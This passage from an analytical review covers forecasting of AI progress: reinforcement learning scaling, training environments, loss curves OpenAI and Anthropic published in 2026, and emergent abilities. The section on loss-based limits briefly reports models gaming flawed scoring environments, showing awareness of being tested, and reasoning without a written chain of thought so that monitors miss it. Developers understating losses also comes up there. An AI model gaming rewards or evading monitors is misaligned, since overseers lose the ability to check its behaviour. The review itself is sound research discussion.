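The effects on untrained subjects were harder still to predict. Cheng and colleagues gave two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. They think this training mostly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has, so the model improves at another task if the strategies that help with mathematics also suit that task, and gets worse if training crowds out a strategy the task needs. The outcome depends on the original model as well as on the training, so a developer can't simply use another company's curve to predict its own results.

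These models had 12 and 14 billion parameters. Frontier developers may have better curves for their own models, but they publish few of them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accuses optimists of "laundering the prestige of pretraining scaling" by expecting reinforcement learning to be just as predictable. He wrote that there was no well-fitted public trend. That was slightly too strong, since Khatri and colleagues had published theirs two months earlier, but it was fair of frontier models.

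Patel also cites a discouraging estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who inferred a trend from charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models. In these charts, a given improvement took twice as many tenfold increases in computing power for reinforcement learning as for letting the model think longer when answering. Moving up one GPT generation, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about a hundredfold increase in computing power for pretraining. Ord estimated that the same improvement would take roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power when answering, and therefore a millionfold increase for reinforcement learning.

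Each step in this estimate is rough, and the trend comes from one company's methods and a few benchmarks. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues show how much the curve can change with better methods. AI kept improving quickly in 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss also started to fall faster that year, so the improvement doesn't settle whether Ord was right about reinforcement learning.

The early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pretraining, and this can't last. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of what pretraining had taken. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would have more than tripled the total, and each one after that would have multiplied it by nearly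 ten. A forecaster who extrapolates from the early years has to allow for this faster growth in total compute as well as for the shape of the curve.

### Building the training tasks

For reinforcement learning, a developer also has to supply an environment: tasks, a place to carry them out (such as a copy of a web browser or a software project), and a way to score the result. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for skills such as using a browser or making financial models in Excel.

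*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how slow it can be to improve a model one ability at a time. At Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, one engineer spends about a week building each environment, which targets a single failure observed in a frontier model. Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who remembers when each increase in scale brought a bundle of new abilities. Now, Wang says, "we put in the work to unlock each one".

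At that rate, 20 engineers could build about a thousand environments a year. A frontier developer could easily afford this, so cost alone wouldn't stop progress. Reed argues that most valuable work leaves no record that a developer could turn into an environment. The internet holds enormous amounts of code, but no comparable record of how people negotiate or run companies. A developer can write a test of negotiating skill, but training on it may teach the AI to pass the test without making it better at negotiating. Even in software, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that one popular benchmark's automatic graders accept.

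Reed concludes that abilities will arrive piecemeal, as developers put AI to work in one field after another. This assumes that skills learned in one environment don't carry over well to others. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues only partly support this, since training on mathematics helped with some unrelated tasks. The work needed to build environments also varies greatly between subjects. A program that checks mathematical proofs can score any number of problems, so nobody has to spend a week on each theorem. One of Patel's readers predicts that AI systems could eventually build environments themselves, although someone would still have to make sure the scoring rewards the right thing.

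If Reed is right, a company that builds an environment for spreadsheets can expect its next model to be better at spreadsheets, and may be able to predict this more confidently than it could when abilities came as a by-product of scale. Outsiders are in a worse position to forecast, because they don't know which environments the company has built.

### How routine the work is

The three claims behind the word "routine" hold up differently in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

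| Claim | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatable | Mostly, at a size the developer has already mastered | Only with stable recipes |
| Forecastable | Loss, over a thousandfold or more; some test scores | Scores on familiar tasks, over a factor of two or three |
| Needs no new ideas | Nearly true of the architecture, less so of data and methods | No |

Llama 3 is the best public evidence that developers can repeat the process. Meta trained the largest version on up to 16,384 chips that had to work in step, so the failure of one could stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unplanned. The unplanned ones came about every three hours on average, and Meta traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to do significant work by hand only three times because software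 handled the rest, and the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The loss rarely spiked, and Meta never had to intervene to correct it.

Moving to a larger size is riskier. Epoch AI wrote in early 2025 that failed training runs were "not uncommon at frontier labs" while the labs worked out how to scale up. Each tenfold increase in computing power requires new hardware and software engineering, and without that work a run may be impossible to coordinate or may give poor results.

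GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's earlier models, but the company's later models didn't build on its size. This is consistent with the forum comment about OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining, though smaller models are also cheaper to run, which is a good reason to prefer them. Meta also had trouble after Llama 3. It announced Behemoth, a very large Llama 4 model, in April 2025 and then postponed its release. Neither case shows that a forecast of loss was wrong, because a model can reach the expected loss and still not be worth its cost.

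A long gap between large runs can have causes other than failure. Epoch AI points out that a cluster of chips can cost ten times as much as the training run, so a $300 million run may require a $3 billion investment. A developer can also gain by waiting. If better methods double the efficiency of training every five months, a developer who waits 17 months gets the equivalent of ten times the computing power at no extra cost.

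xAI's Grok 3 shows how a run can succeed and disappoint at the same time. It used 10 to 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2 and was massively better. But it was only somewhat better than rival models that had used about a tenth as much. Epoch AI's explanation is that xAI's methods were less efficient than its rivals'. Someone who forecast Grok 3 from xAI's earlier models would have done reasonably well, while someone who used the industry's best models as a starting point would have expected too much.

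Forecasts of pretraining loss may become less useful as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its first reasoning model, o1. A developer learns less from an accurate forecast of pretraining loss when a model's abilities depend more on reinforcement learning.

The claim that developers need no new ideas is the weakest, but it has some support. Llama 3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, and the best recipe that Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning consists entirely of existing methods. Finding out which methods worked together still took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours of experiments, but this is normal design in Vincenti's terms. So was Chinchilla, which had a familiar architecture and used no more computing power than Gopher but overturned the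 field's view of how large a model should be.

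## What the loss curves published in 2026 show

Frontier developers rarely publish their losses, so for years outsiders couldn't tell whether pretraining was still improving as it had up to GPT-4. OpenAI published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5 on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. OpenAI's loss had changed little for three years, then began to fall several times faster in early 2026.

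### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to one bit per token. He acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

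OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of code that it had taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the approximate values that Pachocki mentions. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives more exact values for several models. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

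| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 48% |

The gain from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. Over 100 tokens, or a few lines of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the true text about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. If the two models were used to compress the same code, the one with the lower loss would need about 16% less space.

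Pachocki links some of these values to abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. A model with a loss in that range would typically give the correct token a probability of about one half. The unreleased model is within about 0.03 of that range.

### The bend of early 2026

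Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026, after which the loss fell by about 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, roughly seven times as fast.

A forecaster who extrapolated the slow rate of 0.022 a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have expected OpenAI to take 6.8 years to get from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, reaching it around the start of 2030. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with almost exactly that loss, in November 2026, about three years before that date. At the fast rate, the same fall would take less than a year.

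The gain is a trend break rather than a discontinuity, because three years is well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, and OpenAI made it over several models. The loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3 and kept falling through GPT-6.2.

The factor of seven is uncertain. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site. There are so few models that a single one can change the slope considerably. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than it fell over the following two and a half years. A straight line therefore doesn't fit the "slow" period very well, because the period begins with a large drop followed by a long flat stretch.

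The choice of period to compare with the recent one also matters. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only about twice METR's slow rate. If the loss had fallen evenly over those years, it would have reached the same level at the same time, with no bend in the curve.

### Whether the bend could be a measurement error

Loss curves can mislead when models use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, because loss is an average per token and the amount of text in a token varies. Suppose one tokenizer divides a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is about 0.96, so it appears worse.

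Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which roughly doubled the number of possible tokens. If so, the chart may understate progress around 2024, where the curve looks flat. This wouldn't explain the later fall in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again in a way that made each token easier to predict.

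OpenAI also admits that its set of test code is small. This probably affects the level of the curve more than its shape, because every model predicts the same code. If the sample is unusually easy or hard, all the losses shift in roughly the same direction.

Toby Ord raises a more serious concern: he suspects that the shape is an artefact. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and recent models are trained with more focus on code, so they might have improved at predicting code much more than at predicting other text. Ivanov tested a similar possibility on models with published weights. He measured their losses separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and Ivanov concludes that the choice of code matters little.

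That is reassuring about code as a test in general, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI put much more code into its training data in 2026. Raschka names the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices from which developers still get gains. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing losses on several kinds of text, which wouldn't reveal how it trains its models.

### Anthropic's curve

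Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because another company produced them with other data. 机器之心 gives the loss for each model.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
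| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but the companies used different test data, and some text is easier to predict. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models predict better. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, and only roughly.

Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. OpenAI's change stands out partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

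The table suggests that Anthropic's loss has been falling faster, but how much faster depends on how the models are dated. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. However, the second rate dates Mythos Preview by its release and the November model by its training, and models exist inside the company before they are released. An internal model from August already had a loss of 0.238, almost as low as that of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. If Mythos Preview also existed internally three months before its release, the second rate is closer to 0.030 a year.

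Anthropic's pretraining has probably sped up by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2. Its curve shows nothing close to a sevenfold speedup, which suggests that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve has a cause specific to OpenAI.

### What might have caused it

gw proposes such a cause, and calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. During the two years in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining, its researchers went on finding ordinary improvements, and it went on acquiring chips. Once it had solved its problems with pretraining, it could apply all of this at once. Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time, and March is close to where METR's lines meet. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. By gw's reckoning, five or six months separated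 Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, enough for a few overlapping runs of increasing size.

This explanation requires no speed-up in research, and it fits the average of 0.04 a year. It is also consistent with the milder change at Anthropic, which had no comparable stall to recover from. gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its analysis.

GPT-5.5's loss fits this account less well. OpenAI apparently released Spud as GPT-5.5, since Brockman described both as the result of two years of research. Yet GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. If Spud included two years of saved-up research, most of the effect on loss appeared only in later models. Perhaps GPT-5.5 was much smaller than GPT-4.5 and matched its loss through better methods, which OpenAI then applied at a larger scale.

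Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates, which would help decide between the explanations. If GPT-6.2 Astra took a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4.5, the improvement may follow a familiar scaling law. If it took about the same amount, OpenAI must have found much better methods or data.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in the models' abilities. If the same holds at OpenAI, then size explains less of the bend, and it matters more who or what found the better algorithms.

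AI may have found some of them. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI, and OpenAI's researchers were also using far more AI by the summer of 2026. But that help grew gradually, and much of it came after February, so it better explains a curve that keeps getting steeper than a sudden bend. Both explanations could be right, since OpenAI could have recovered from a stall early in the year and then gone faster with AI's help.

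### Abilities did not bend at the same time

METR found no break in February 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index of abilities. If pretraining loss were a complete measure of ability, OpenAI's models should have started to improve much faster at that point.

The index had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration, while Anthropic's show none that year but a similar one in late 2025.

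| Company | Abilities sped up | Loss began to fall faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | late 2025 | 2026, less clearly |

nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks in ability have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. At OpenAI this is convincing, because hardly anything changed in pretraining. At Anthropic it is less certain, because the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between early 2025 and April 2026, so better pretraining could have contributed.

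OpenAI's models show how much loss and ability can diverge. The scores below use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and come from Kaplan's reply, as 机器之心 reports it.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

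The table also shows why the index has no bend in 2026. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss did not change. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.14. The comparison is rough because about half of those 19 months came before the bend in the loss curve. Still, OpenAI's models improved at least as quickly in the first period, when pretraining contributed almost nothing.

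On 5 December METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of thought. Both indexes let a model use output tokens flexibly, so its score depends on this ability as well as on pretraining. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly in pretraining in 2026.

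The weakness of this hypothesis is that it needs a coincidence. Progress in using tokens would have had to slow at about the same time as progress in pretraining sped up, and by about the right amount to keep the index on a straight line. A company with limited researchers and chips might produce such a pattern by moving them from one kind of work to the other, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did.

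### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated the same gap, finding that abilities at a fixed loss rise 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's pretraining loss, adjusted for differences in tokenizer. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

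At any given loss, the predicted score rises by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight score gained over the reasoning era. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or other text, but less stable when the analysis included only one company's models.

This figure may understate the largest gains from post-training. OpenAI gained 22 points in less than a year between GPT-4o and o3, and Anthropic gained 10.5 points in eight months between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, both with almost no change in loss. Those scores are on Anthropic's version of the index, so they aren't strictly comparable with Ivanov's. But every model in Ivanov's data was already a reasoning model, so the estimate covers the steady improvement of a known method and leaves out the gain from first adopting one.

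### The proposal for limits based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal. As Kaplan summarises it, developers could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

Loss has practical advantages for this purpose because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a maximum as a benchmark score does when models answer nearly everything correctly. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model becomes an agent. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis than computing power, because so much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure supports this,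 since most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California and New York use in their AI laws.

For the proposal to work, a developer has to be able to predict before or during a run whether the model will cross the limit, which scaling laws make realistic. Whoever sets the limit has to know roughly what a model at that loss could do, which is much harder. The relation between loss and danger also has to stay the same while the limit is in force. Ivanov's estimate suggests that it won't, since a loss that is safe this year would correspond to a score almost seven points higher next year.

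If developers set limits 0.05 apart, OpenAI would take more than two years to get from one to the next at its old rate, but less than four months at its new rate. Researchers would have to reach each milestone in understanding and monitoring within that time, or the company would have to wait.

Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval from about a third to three quarters of the current speed. That slowdown might still be worthwhile. But the data come from developers who were free to improve pretraining, and a cap would push them to put all their effort into post-training.

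Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect some gains in ability. Under a limit between 0.88 and 0.90, OpenAI would have had to stop before GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, the more capable model.

He also thinks developers could easily make their losses look worse than necessary. For example, according to 机器之心, a developer might change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, add a second training objective, or test the model on data in an unfamiliar format. The model could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and no customer would notice, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on an index of abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the same problem, a model that never produces the letter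 Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text.

The remaining drawback of capping pretraining is the risk to safety. Companies would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, perhaps even slipping next-token prediction into that stage. Kaplan thinks this is the riskier route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and heavy training can magnify a scoring mistake in any of them. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) also reports.

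As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. From the weakest to the strongest in pretraining, their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its low score. With only four models and this confound, the audits are weak support for the claim.

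However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss more of their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining. Whether a cap on pretraining makes AI safer or less safe depends on whether the monitors will improve fast enough, which is still unknown.

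Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what models can do after all their training, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a developer would wait some days after training a new model before using it for research. These additions address the objection that loss misses too much, but they lose much of the simplicity that made a limit on loss attractive. Nobody can know a model's final abilities before its reinforcement learning is finished.

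### Whether the bend counts against routine development

Scaling laws don't predict when a developer will start larger runs or find better methods. Either change can bend the curve over time sharply, even if the developer forecasts each run perfectly. OpenAI's chart shows what each model achieved but not what OpenAI had predicted, so the bend is not evidence that any single run came as a surprise.

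OpenAI's leaders seem to have expected large improvements, at least in general terms. According to The Decoder, Pachocki told reporters when the company released GPT-5.5 to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Executives often make such promises, but the loss did fall quickly over the following months.

Outsiders were worse off because none of them had the loss series before November. Even someone who had it at the start of 2026 would probably have extended the trend and been wrong by years. Extending the capabilities index would have worked much better, because its trend didn't change. Loss was therefore harder to forecast by date than the index, although it is the easiest quantity to forecast for a given run.

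The bend matters more for the other two claims about routine engineering. If gw is right, OpenAI couldn't reliably repeat pretraining at a larger size for two years, which counts against repeatability. But it then succeeded by accumulating ordinary improvements, so it may not have needed a great new idea. If better algorithms account for most of the fall, as Kaplan says of Anthropic's progress, new ideas were essential, even if each was small.

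The next few models should help to show which explanation is better. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.032 above 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. If 2026 was a year of catching up and the loss now falls at its average rate since GPT-4, a model will reach 0.70 around September 2027. At the rate before the bend, that would happen in the spring of 2028, and at the rate since the bend, around February 2027. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

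## Whether abilities can be forecast from loss and trends

A developer that can predict its next model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Researchers have argued about this step since 2022. They can now forecast scores on many known tests, sometimes before small models can answer any of the questions, but they have no method for predicting which new abilities a lower loss will bring. Forecasts that extend trends in ability over time did fairly well in 2025 and early 2026, but at least one badly underestimated models' progress in mathematics.

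### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that scaling laws were turning development from "artisanal trial-and-error" into something more like engineering, because a developer could calculate the cost of reaching a given loss. But particular abilities didn't improve as smoothly as loss. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

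Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting the average for a whole season. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the model learns to add and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero, its average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to see in the loss curve.

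A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. It lists dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Some techniques were emergent too. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step helped with mathematics problems only once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

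A flat performance curve can mislead experts, as happened with a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw a single example first. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much computing power.

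The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, another team got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

### What the choice of metric explains

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability

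pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

If a test counts only fully completed 50-step tasks, a model's score can go from almost nothing to 8% and then 61% while its accuracy on each step improves steadily. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 questions on a test, and a researcher might then conclude that it lacks the ability.

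Schaeffer and his colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, one for exact answers and one for multiple choice. Schaeffer's team also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing harsh metrics.

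This explanation makes sudden jumps less mysterious, because nothing sudden has to happen inside the network, but the jumps can still surprise people in practice. A model that gets 45 of 50 steps right is of little use to a customer who needs the whole job done, or to a criminal who needs the whole attack to work. Small errors in the per-step forecast also grow with the length of the task. If a developer expects a per-step success rate of 0.98 and gets 0.99, the model completes 61% of 50-step tasks instead of the expected 36%.

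Real mistakes aren't independent, and a model may notice some of them. A model that gets 90% of steps right on the first attempt and then fixes nine out of ten mistakes effectively gets 99% right. Learning to check its own work could therefore raise its success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%, even if its first attempts got no better. A forecast based only on first attempts would miss this improvement.

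Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. They pointed out that this trend didn't show when the scores would start to rise. Many of their other examples were also multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer free of mistakes.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the metric explanation on exams of this kind. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their losses with their scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

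On the two exams, they also tried metrics that give partial credit. The probability given to the correct answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, improved earlier, but this can happen without any learning about the subject. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, its score is 0.75. This matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score in 2023 to make some of the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappear.

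The metric argument therefore seems right for arithmetic and for long tasks in general, but it doesn't fully explain the exams.

### Why test scores are hard to forecast

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The right answer is three times as likely as before, but the larger model chooses the wrong one.

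Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five families of models and 12 multiple-choice tests to measure how closely the result on each question followed the computing power used in training. On a set of science questions, the probability of the right answer among all possible text had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40%, and turning the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore the relationship. They suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

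*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the best-known count of failures. It reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along the simple curve that forecasters had proposed. On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The trends also changed with the details of the experiment. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

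The 39% counts only close fits to one kind of curve, and some of the failures have ordinary causes, so it isn't a fixed limit on what people can forecast. One task seemed to have no trend because the models in that study were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared when another study covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues note that training neural networks was once notoriously hard and later became routine, and they think forecasts of task scores might improve in the same way.

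Knowing how well a model does at one task doesn't help much in predicting how well it will do at another. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, tried to predict 34 models' scores on graduate-level science questions from their scores on software repair. For models from developers left out of the fit, the predictions missed by about nine points on average, and the 95% range for a new model was 16 points either way. This is a rough estimate by a single author, based mostly on scores developers reported themselves, but a range of 32 points would cover most of the difference between a mediocre model and an excellent one.

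### Forecasts from models that still fail

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to get information from these models.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained weak models further on the task itself. With enough examples, models that had performed at chance began to succeed, and more examples allowed even weaker models to succeed. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to the few examples a user might put in a prompt, to predict the loss at which models would succeed without extra training.

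On four tests, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases, they worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. But an error of 0.1 would be far too large at the frontier, because under the original Chinchilla formula, a developer would need about 30 times Chinchilla's computing power to lower its loss by that much.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the test easier instead of training the model. They showed models the beginning of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words hidden. Without hints, the models in one family stayed near zero on school mathematics problems until they had taken 10²² operations to train. With half the words of the solution visible, models with about a thousandth of that computing power already scored above 7%.

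Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and a bit more help had much the same effect as a larger model. In simplified form, their formula is

accuracy = S(aC + bH + c)

where S is an S-shaped curve, C is the logarithm of computing power, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are constants. The full version also allows for a floor and a ceiling. The researchers fit it to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of the large model.

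The longest forecast used another kind of help, mixing each model's predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. It used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with a thousand times as many, and came within three points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low after adding models up to a hundred times larger. Across all the tests and model families, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

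The method needs careful measurement. The school mathematics forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of the smaller models and averaged them, but by 10.2 points when they used only the original copies. The method also needs verified solutions with clear reasoning, which van Adrichem and colleagues expect to become harder to find for problems that the best models can't yet solve.

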